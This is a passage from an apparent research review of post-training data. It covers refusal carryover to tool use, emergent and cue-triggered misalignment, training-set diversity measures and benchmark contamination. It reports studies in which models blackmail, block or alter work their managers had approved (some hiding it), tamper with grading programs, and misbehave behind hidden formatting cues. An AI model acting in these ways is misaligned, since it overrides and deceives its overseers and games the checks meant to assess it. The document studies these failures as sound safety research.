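Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, also found that chat training can carry over. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. They measured how often the models fetched a web page to help with other harmful requests. The rate fell by 19.6 percentage points for one model, 54.8 for another and 61.5 for a third, while all three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four models gave no clear result. Two of these stopped using the tool for harmless requests, so their drop in harmful calls doesn't show that they had learned to refuse.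 With one run per model, this is only preliminary evidence that training on written refusals can carry over to tool use.

Safety training with agent tasks is a more direct approach. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, attribute unsafe agents to a lack of such training. Fine-tuning three families of models on agent-specific safety data improved their safety by 35.8% to 79.5% on a test of harmful agent tasks. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested 19 open-weight models as agents, and all scored poorly on safety. Four models given safety training on agent tasks kept an average of 84% of their safety improvement after later training for helpfulness, but safer models were consistently less helpful.

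Plaut's tasks were mostly legitimate requests that a careless agent could carry out harmfully, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Refusal is often the wrong response to these. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training can't make agents safe, because whether an action is harmful depends on what the user has authorized, and that information isn't in the text the model sees. It recommends restricting each agent's permissions from outside the model. The argument for limiting permissions is strong, but it doesn't explain why models carry out plainly harmful requests that they refuse in chat. Plaut's models also became safer on tasks they hadn't trained on, so training can teach some caution about legitimate requests.

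### How much a perfect score proves

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, while Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. The zero scores for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence of generalization because Anthropic trained both models on situations like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Anthropic also changed many other parts of its training between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so the improvement can't be credited to prompt variety alone.

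The test has become less informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the published blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario 48 times with four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and none took the harmful action. The paper suggests that developers' training may now cover these public scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using models pretrained before the scenarios were published.

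Their evidence still comes from one company, Anthropic, which designed both the training and most of the tests. The experiments used mainly mid-sized and small Claude models. Anthropic has applied the methods to larger models and seen improvements, but has no systematic evidence on how the effects change with size.

Researchers continue to find failures in new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI laboratory where managers had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 5 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tuned this one on a few of the models, so the figures don't show how often such behaviour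 occurs in ordinary use or which model is safest.

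## Can formatting cues in training data control later behaviour?

Gaps in coverage can make a model behave well in one setting and badly in another, and so can a training set that is varied overall but uniform within each source. Developers usually assemble post-training data from many datasets, each made for one purpose and often with its own wording and layout. If nearly all the prompts in one format come with one kind of response, the format predicts the response, and the model can learn to respond to the format instead of to whatever made the response appropriate.

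The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset, so the model mostly saw the word in requests for code. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the finished model sometimes writes code when a user asks an ordinary question in formal language.

### Tracing odd behaviour to its source

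Murray and colleagues built two tools for studying such links. SURF searches for failures and needs only the model's responses. The user describes a failure, such as contradicting someone who is right. A language model then writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian". A judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature $a$ the weight

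$$w(a)=\sum_{j:\,a\in A_j}s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of features. The next round draws features in proportion to these weights, so the search concentrates on combinations that cause the failure.

TURF looks for the cause of a failed response in the training data, so it requires access to that data. A language model first describes each training prompt and each training response in ten short phrases. TURF takes the phrases that best describe what was wrong with the failed response, finds the 1,000 closest matches among the training responses, and counts the features that their prompts share. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts in formal, elaborate language. TURF doesn't adjust the count for how common a feature is in the rest of the data, so the count can suggest a cause but can't establish one.

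The table shows the percentage of SURF's final prompts that produced each failure, out of 75 per model.

| Model | Unneeded code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |

These figures measure how well a deliberate search for failures worked, so they don't show how often users would see one. Rewording the prompts reduced failure rates only slightly, but adding Anthropic's published system prompts reduced them much more for the Claude models.

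In one strange case, Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The researchers then tried many wordings of another true sum, 20 times each. Haiku always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". It could evidently work out the sum, but something about the wording made it contradict itself. Anthropic's training data isn't public, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause.

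### Breaking a link by rebalancing the data

Because Tülu 3's training data is public, Murray and colleagues could test causes by retraining the model. The model sometimes denies true facts about inventions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, paired with responses that correctly reject the premise. The data has few questions in the same format with a true premise, so the model learned to reject questions in that format.

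The researchers retrained the model with different numbers of false-premise and true-premise questions. The model denied fewer true inventions when they removed false-premise questions or added true-premise ones. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises, so they kept the intended skill. The 250 false-premise questions belong to a set of about 11,000 prompts that train the model to push back against users. Removing the rest of that set also lowered the rate of false denials, so one source can strengthen a habit learned from another.

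The researchers ran a cleaner test on a harmless quirk of Tülu 3, which often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase follows 93% of such problems in its training data. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data, the model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without it, how often the model used it depended on the mix. The model seems to learn roughly how often a behaviour follows a cue, and developers can change that frequency.

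Such links can also lower benchmark scores. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets contains far more LaTeX, a notation for formulas, than the others, and 65% of its responses use a Python algebra package. Adding LaTeX markup to other maths problems, without changing their content, made the model use the package 50% more often. The model could not run the code and sometimes invented the output, so its accuracy fell. Other models similarly lose accuracy under an unfamiliar template.

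### Early evidence from safety templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already seen a format affect safety in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This data contains nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on it still weakened the model's refusals. The researchers varied whether the template included a safety prompt, which instructs the model to be helpful but safe, and then sent the model 400 plainly harmful requests.

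| Template in fine-tuning | Template in testing | Harmful responses | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | With safety prompt | 0% | 6.5% |
| With safety prompt | With safety prompt | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Without safety prompt | With safety prompt | 1.1% | 30.0% |
| Without safety prompt | Without safety prompt | 11.0% | 33.4% |

Fine-tuning with the safety prompt made the prompt much less effective, because the model learned to answer every question that followed it. If the developer added the safety prompt only after fine-tuning, the model stayed almost as safe as before and kept most of its improvement in maths.

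The benefit came from testing with a safety prompt that wasn't used in the maths training. A mismatch between templates alone wasn't enough, since the model from the last row gave harmful responses to 20.5% of requests in another template that also had no safety prompt.

Lyu and colleagues also added 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to the training data. When training and testing used the same template, the model then gave harmful responses to at most 2.5% of the plain harmful requests. The safety examples helped less against harmful requests hidden at the end of maths problems. With the safety prompt in both templates, the model gave harmful responses to 12% of these hidden requests, compared with 38% without the safety examples and none before fine-tuning. Most of the safety examples were direct, single-sentence requests, whereas the hidden requests looked like the maths problems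 the model had learned to answer.

### Misalignment behind a cue

A more serious version of the problem involves emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in good data, which had seemed to be a remedy, can leave the bad behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the harmful data.

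They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chats and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. In half of the tests, a system prompt told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string.

With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when told to answer as a Python string, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even in mixtures with 90% insecure code. A small share of ordinary chats was therefore enough to keep a standard test from detecting the misalignment. With the instruction, GPT-4o's rate was only slightly higher at 90% insecure code (25.0%) than at 20%, so adding more chats did little to weaken the link between the Python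 format and misaligned answers.

In this experiment, the harmful and harmless data differed in both format and subject. The researchers also built a dataset made up entirely of recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. After training on a version with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. These questions were selected, so the average effect was probably smaller. The harmful answers were unrelated to poisoning food, so the fish cue had triggered broad misbehaviour.

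Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 ordinary chats. With the Python string, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. A standard test without the string would miss most of this small remaining risk.

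Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data has two effects, a general shift in behaviour and a tendency that depends on context. Betley and colleagues' original GPT-4o model fits this account, giving misaligned answers 20% of the time in general and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled its coding data. Mixing in ordinary chats removed the general shift but left much of the context-dependent tendency.

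### Format, task and topic

Two studies tested which features of the data determine where misalignment spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed only the format, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as answers to someone asking for advice. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Data in the form of advice, which looked more like the test questions, caused more misalignment than data in the form of code. Turning a paragraph of advice into a function may also make its content less explicit, so format might not explain the whole difference.

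They also measured how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data, using the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates the relationship for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

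Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a prompt's topic from its task. They wrote harmful training data on three topics (medicine, finance and sport) for each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned a separate model on each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For instance, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarizing a medical text.

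The same pattern appeared in an artificial language where the researchers could set exactly how similar the tasks and topics were. A developer looking for hidden misalignment should therefore vary the task as well as the topic, although some tasks offer more opportunity for harm than others, as advice leaves more room for a dangerous recommendation than a summary does.

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment was easy to reverse. Further training on good data from almost any of the 12 combinations brought it close to zero on a broad test, even when the good data involved a different task from the harmful data. This agrees fairly well with the 0.41% that remained after 10,000 ordinary chats, but it seems to contradict the results on conditional misalignment. The broad test reported an average across all four tasks, which a rare failure triggered by a specific formatting cue would barely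 change.

### When clean data creates the cue

In the insecure-code experiments, the harmful data caused harm by itself, and mixing it with other data only limited where the harm appeared. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where harmful data had almost no effect until they added clean data.

The researchers first told a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A new model trained on the combined set answered in German to 72.0% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no such effect,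 so the longer training can't explain the result. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared.

The effect also occurred with misalignment. In the harmful examples, the model gamed the stated grading criterion under a system prompt that gave it the sole goal of passing the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary system prompt. Each training set had 970 examples.

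| Training data | Misaligned answers, grading prompt | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | close to 4% |
| 970 harmful examples | 6.7% | – |
| 194 harmful, 776 clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The model trained on a fifth as many harmful examples gave more than twice as many misaligned answers. The researchers took the checkpoint with the highest rate of misaligned answers from each run, which inflates the scores of both trained models. The clean data had to resemble the harmful data to have this effect. The rate was 6.0% when the clean data was school maths problems and 9.7% when it was general instructions.

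The explanation is a tie like the one Barzdukas and colleagues described. When every number list comes from Michael, the model can link the German trait to either the task or the name, and both fit the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model then tends to link it to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists for other users rule out the task, so the model links the trait to Michael. Lin and colleagues broke a tie in Sokoban the same way, with random command words, but this made the model follow the instructions.

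Clarke and colleagues also described this with a simple regression. The share of the trait that appears on prompts with the cue is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of harmful and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the harmful ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the cue. With $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the researchers' illustrative values, 5,000 harmful examples alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76, but adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

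The formula reproduces the general pattern but not every result. For example, it doesn't predict that a small Gemma model would learn to answer in German from 50,000 or more harmful lists without any clean ones. The experiments used a small image classifier and two language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether the effect occurs at the scale of a commercial model. Even so, a developer can't conclude that a dataset is safe just because a model trained on it alone behaves well.

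### What is known for reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from SFT, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 before and after its later stages, preference training and RLVR. Some of the links learned in SFT became stronger and others weaker, with no clear pattern, but they generally did not disappear. After RLVR on maths, the model still tended to respond to LaTeX by using the algebra package.

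Reinforcement learning can also amplify a small fault in the SFT data. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could earn the reward either by solving a number puzzle or by tampering with the program that checked the solution. Six of eight models didn't learn to cheat from RLVR alone. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned these models before RLVR on about 15,600 solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. After RLVR, two of the larger Qwen models cheated over 96% of the time, though Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

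A model trained to answer in one format can also keep using it when a prompt asks for another. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on school maths with a reward for answers in a box. They then asked it to put the answer after four hash signs, which the original model did 95.45% of the time. After training, that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Training on hash signs did not stop the model from using boxes on request, so the effect also depends on which format the model is trained on.

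Misleading hints are another kind of cue. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added sentences such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions when B was wrong. They compared Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 models before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning, and the hints had a stronger effect afterwards in 12 of 13 tests. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary chat examples, none with hints, was also enough to make it follow hints in the chat format. Meta's own chat model, which started from the same base as Tülu 3, was less easily misled, so reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model this susceptible.

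The closest evidence from a commercial developer is an Anthropic experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe. Models that had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning also became misaligned more broadly. RLHF on chat prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tests. The experiment doesn't show whether this was due to a learned cue or a lack of agent prompts in the safety training.

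### What mixing does to a cue

Mixing in good data lowers the share of harmful examples in the whole training set, but it doesn't necessarily change how well a cue predicts harm. A hypothetical training set with 1,000 poisonous fish recipes illustrates this.

| Harmless recipes added | Poisonous share of all recipes | Poisonous share of fish recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 meat | 20% | 100% |
| 8,000 meat | 11% | 100% |
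| 4,000 meat and 4,000 fish | 11% | 20% |

Adding harmless fish recipes weakens the link between fish and poison. Doubling the number of meat recipes only makes the data look cleaner, because every fish recipe is still poisonous. Murray and colleagues' results on inventions suggest that adding harmless examples with the cue works, though they involved a much milder failure. This approach also requires the developer to know what the cue is.

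A developer who doesn't know could remove the formatting differences between sources before combining them, as Clarke and colleagues propose but have not tested. Choosing a random template for each example, regardless of its source, should have the same effect while keeping the templates varied. Neither method would help with the fish recipes, because the cue there is the subject of the prompt, which reformatting can't remove.

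## How should a prompt set be measured and curated?

A prompt set can cover many subjects in only one format, or the reverse, so developers need several measures of its diversity. The simplest measures count duplicate prompts. Others estimate how much the prompts differ in meaning, and a more recent one compares how each example would change a model's weights.

### Counting copies

To find exact duplicates, a program removes differences in spacing and capitals and then computes a hash for each prompt, a short code that identical texts share. Finding near copies means comparing smaller pieces. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity of two prompts' n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of n-grams, it is

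$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The pens and pencils questions in the invented maths set each contain eight different runs of three words. They share five, out of eleven in total, so their similarity is about 0.45. A filter that removes pairs above 0.7 would keep both, even though the arithmetic is identical. Long templates cause the opposite error, because two unrelated questions inside the same 100-word instruction score as near copies. Developers should strip the template before counting.

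A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs, so large pipelines avoid comparing them all. They usually use MinHash, which gives each text a short signature and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts from their signatures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-step version for pretraining data. It removes exact copies with hashes, finds likely near copies with MinHash, and confirms them with edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other).

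Undetected duplicates of a problem raise its reuse factor. If a problem has ten copies in the set and training makes five passes, the model trains on it 50 times, twice the highest reuse factor that Tan and colleagues found harmless.

### Distance and the Vendi score

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The most popular embedding-based measure of diversity is the average distance between all pairs of texts, but it levels off as the number of kinds of prompt grows. If a large set consists of $k$ equal clusters, with identical prompts inside each cluster and a distance of 1 between clusters, the average distance is $1-1/k$. This is 0.75 for four clusters, and doubling the number of clusters from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

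*The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts a measure from ecology, where researchers estimate the effective number of species in a habitat. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all $n$ prompts, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which sum to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

For clusters of identical prompts with no similarity between clusters, the eigenvalues that aren't zero are the clusters' shares of the set. Four equal clusters have eigenvalues of 0.25 each, so the entropy is $\log 4$ and the score is exactly 4. If one cluster holds 97% of the prompts and the other three hold 1% each, the entropy is

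$$-0.97\log 0.97-3\times0.01\log 0.01\approx0.168,$$

and the score is about 1.18. Both sets contain four kinds of prompt, but the second is barely more diverse than a set with only one. The score also falls when the clusters resemble each other. With four equal clusters and a similarity of 0.5 between them, the eigenvalues are 0.625 and three times 0.125, and the score is about 2.9.

The score ranges from 1, when all prompts are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. Copying every prompt ten times leaves the score unchanged because the shares stay the same, so developers still need to count duplicates. Computing the eigenvalues of a matrix with a million rows would be impractical, but if the similarity is the dot product of embeddings with $d$ numbers each, a much smaller $d\times d$ matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues.

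In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on series of five datasets. Within each series, the datasets differed only in the number of groups, in how evenly the items filled the groups, or in how far apart the groups were. A good measure should rank the five datasets correctly, and on simulated data the Vendi score and average distance both came close. On sentences from Wikipedia, the best measure was Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. The correlation for average distance fell to about half its value on the simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

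A diversity measure depends as much on the embedding as on the formula. When the researchers used an embedding model that represents writing style, the measures could not detect differences in subject. Likewise, a prompt set with a thousand subjects but only one template may score as diverse with an embedding that represents subject, so developers should count templates separately.

### Measuring diversity by gradients

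Ranking datasets correctly by diversity doesn't establish that the more diverse ones produce better models. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, tested this with more than 300 training runs. They also introduced a measure called G-Vendi, which replaces embeddings with gradients. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, a small model $\pi_\phi$ with half a billion parameters supplies the vector

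$$g(x,y)=\frac{-\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\lVert\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\rVert}.$$

A random projection shortens each gradient vector to 1,024 numbers, and G-Vendi is the Vendi score of the shortened vectors. The idea is that a training step on one example lowers the loss on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. Examples whose gradients point in many directions should therefore help with a wider range of new problems.

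The researchers had a language model write 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 subsets with different levels of diversity, fine-tuned a model on each and tested it on seven unseen benchmarks for its task. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and performance on those benchmarks, for training sets of equal size.

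| Measure | Maths | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Variety of reasoning skills, labelled by a language model | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| How improbable the text is to a language model | −0.63 | 0.60 |

G-Vendi predicted performance best, but the embedding measures also did fairly well. Models trained on 10,000 varied examples often beat models trained on 100,000 less varied ones on unseen benchmarks, but size mattered more than diversity on tests that resembled the training data.

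Embedding measures can still give a higher score to the set that produces the weaker model. The researchers generated one set of maths problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas (descriptions of people, which steer the topic and wording), and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 problems from each, the model trained on the first set averaged 54.8 on the unseen benchmarks, and the model trained on the second averaged 38.2. G-Vendi was higher for the first set (63.2 against 51.9), but the Vendi score of the embeddings was slightly higher for the second (24.5 against 22.0). Varying the characters and topics in maths problems evidently improves generalization less than varying how the problems are solved.

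Jung and colleagues then used gradients to choose new synthetic data. They grouped the existing examples by gradient, had a language model write more, and kept only those that fell into the smaller groups. Repeating this produced about a million maths problems, with solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 75.3% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for a DeepSeek model of the same size whose teacher had 671 billion parameters. For natural language inference, a model trained on 515,000 synthetic examples averaged 74.3%, compared with 66.2% for one trained on the best existing mixture, which was about twice as large.

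Those comparisons between finished models don't isolate diversity, because the data also came from different generators. In a closer comparison, the researchers scaled up synthetic maths data with and without the gradient step. Plain generation and generation with personas stopped helping somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, but the gradient-selected data kept helping.

All of these runs used instruction tuning. G-Vendi depends on the response as well as the prompt, and reinforcement learning has no fixed response. A developer could substitute a sampled response, but the study didn't test whether the score would then predict what a model learns from RLVR.

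### Copies of test questions

Copies within the training set and copies of test questions cause different problems. A prompt that appears too often in training gets too much weight and may encourage overfitting, but a clean test can detect the damage. If the training set contains the test questions, the test itself becomes unreliable. Suppose a model can solve a share $a$ of new problems, always solves the ones it has trained on, and has trained on a share $c$ of the test. Its measured accuracy is

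$$a+c\,(1-a).$$

If a model solves half of new problems and every leaked one, leaking a tenth of the test raises its score from 50% to 55%. That five-point increase is larger than many of the gains researchers report for new training methods.

Such leaks are common in RLVR data. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced 1.45 million training items back to 20 original sources and found 36,148 that closely matched questions from 14 maths benchmarks. Some training sets directly included benchmarks, and others contained test questions with minor formatting changes. They then trained two Qwen3 base models on two popular datasets, with and without the leaked items. The average in the table covers seven maths benchmarks and excludes MATH500, which they used to choose checkpoints.

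| Model and dataset | Average, with leaks | Average, without | MATH500, with leaks | MATH500, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, DeepScaleR | 14.1 | 14.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| 1.7 billion, DAPO-Math-17k | 14.6 | 15.0 | 59.7 | 58.5 |
| 8 billion, DeepScaleR | 24.4 | 26.1 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| 8 billion, DAPO-Math-17k | 29.4 | 29.6 | 79.4 | 77.7 |

These averages rose slightly after the leaks were removed, so they don't support Huang and colleagues' suggestion that gains on contaminated datasets may partly come from memorization. MATH500 scores fell in three of four cases, by at most 1.7 points, which is weak evidence of inflation. The effect may be small because the models had already seen many of the questions in pretraining. Tu and colleagues found signs of this for MATH500 in an earlier Qwen model. Cleaning the RLVR prompts can't undo that exposure, so a benchmark newer than the model's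 pretraining data is a safer test.

In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) compared rules for finding questions from six benchmarks that had leaked into 16 RLVR maths datasets. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test questions without knowing which pairs the rules had flagged. The table shows each rule's results on the datasets and benchmark questions that Xin reserved for the final check, then the number of items it removed from the full 1.67 million.

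| Rule | Flagged pairs that were real leaks | Real leaks found | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Also embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Also embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Language model judges the likely matches | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The judge was clearly the most accurate, though the share of leaks found covers only leaks that an initial search had proposed. The loosest embedding rule mostly removed legitimate problems, which made up 52 of the 59 removals that Xin checked in full. Yet even that rule removed less than 1% of the data, so a developer who can't afford a judge may reasonably accept the mistakes. Xin didn't train models on the cleaned data, so the study doesn't show whether the choice of method affects performance.

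Huang and colleagues flagged about 2.5% of their items, and the judge in Xin's study flagged about 0.08%. These rates are hard to compare because the studies used different benchmarks and definitions. Xin didn't count a question with changed numbers as a leak, but such a question can still make a test easier, and ordinary filters rarely catch it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined this problem by applying published removal methods to confirmed pairs of questions with the same meaning, and found that the methods removed few of the pairs.

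### What published recipes do

To limit repetition in InstructGPT's prompt set, Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and accepted at most 200 from each user, so that a few heavy users couldn't dominate the set. They also split training and test prompts by user, which kept one person's similar requests from appearing in both.

Recent recipes allow some repeated prompts. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes instruction-tuning data with up to 16 copies of some maths and coding prompts, each with a different response. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA made many passes over small instruction-tuning datasets and few over large ones. Its later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions removing exact duplicate question-answer pairs from a set of visual reasoning problems. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for models that take images and video,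 goes further and keeps the instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning prompts completely separate.

Most of these developers also filter by difficulty. Ai2 discards zero-variance prompts during training and refills the batch. NVIDIA measures beforehand how hard tasks are for the current model, then uses the results to decide which questions go to instruction tuning and which to reinforcement learning. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), training only on hard prompts gave the best results and training only on easy ones the worst, with mixed sets in between. Earlier studies disagree about which difficulty works best, and this result does not settle the question.

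To set the mixture for instruction tuning, Ai2 started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. The table shows some of the results, with the average taken over nine benchmarks.

| Training data | Average | Instruction following | Maths | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 39.2 | 35.7 | 74.6 | 35.4 |
| With chat prompts | 44.2 | 48.8 | 74.0 | 28.7 |
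| With precise instructions | 45.9 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 25.0 |
| With safety prompts | 40.9 | 40.9 | 74.2 | 31.7 |
| With more verified problems | 47.3 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 39.6 |

Every addition raised the average, and Ai2 kept at least part of every source it tested. But three of the four lowered the coding score, which the average alone would not have shown. The additions also increased the total amount of data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of volume.

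NVIDIA has changed how it mixes reinforcement learning environments as it has added more of them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* trained on all environments together because training on a single one often caused lasting losses on other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues saw little such forgetting, but only in short runs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) kept the joint stage but moved software engineering into its own stage, because those rollouts are much slower. By *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, each domain supplied so few prompts per batch that its training signal had weakened, so after the joint stage NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into one.

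All these developers compare their data with benchmarks, but they use different rules. Ai2 removes a training example if it contains at least half of a test question's eight-token runs, ignoring common phrases and strings of maths symbols. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA strips templates, searches by word overlap and embeddings, and then has a language model judge the closest matches. This removed 20,671 post-training examples, about 0.09%, including 5,878 for reinforcement learning. In a test on disguised copies of benchmark questions, the judge missed 12.5% from one benchmark and 20.9% from another, and wrongly flagged one unrelated question.

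Other reports give similarly small numbers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed 27 of 12,999 prompts, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) removed 4,187 examples from its instruction-tuning data. A low count is reassuring only if the rule can find reworded copies.

### A procedure for curating prompts

The steps below combine published practice with the experiments in earlier sections. Some have much better support than others.

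| Step | Support | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove copies and test questions | Mostly custom; one labelled comparison of detection rules | One embedding per prompt and a judge for the closest matches |
| Split by source and template | Custom | Very little |
| Look for formats that predict behaviour | Controlled experiments, mainly in instruction tuning | Low for counting; retraining to confirm a cause |
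| Vary templates and reward following them | Controlled experiments, mostly on small models | No extra rollouts |
| Hold out whole tasks and settings | Controlled experiments show that results differ; which to hold out is custom | Extra tests, and fewer tasks to train on |
| Track old abilities | Controlled experiments | Tests before and after; any replay takes up training time |

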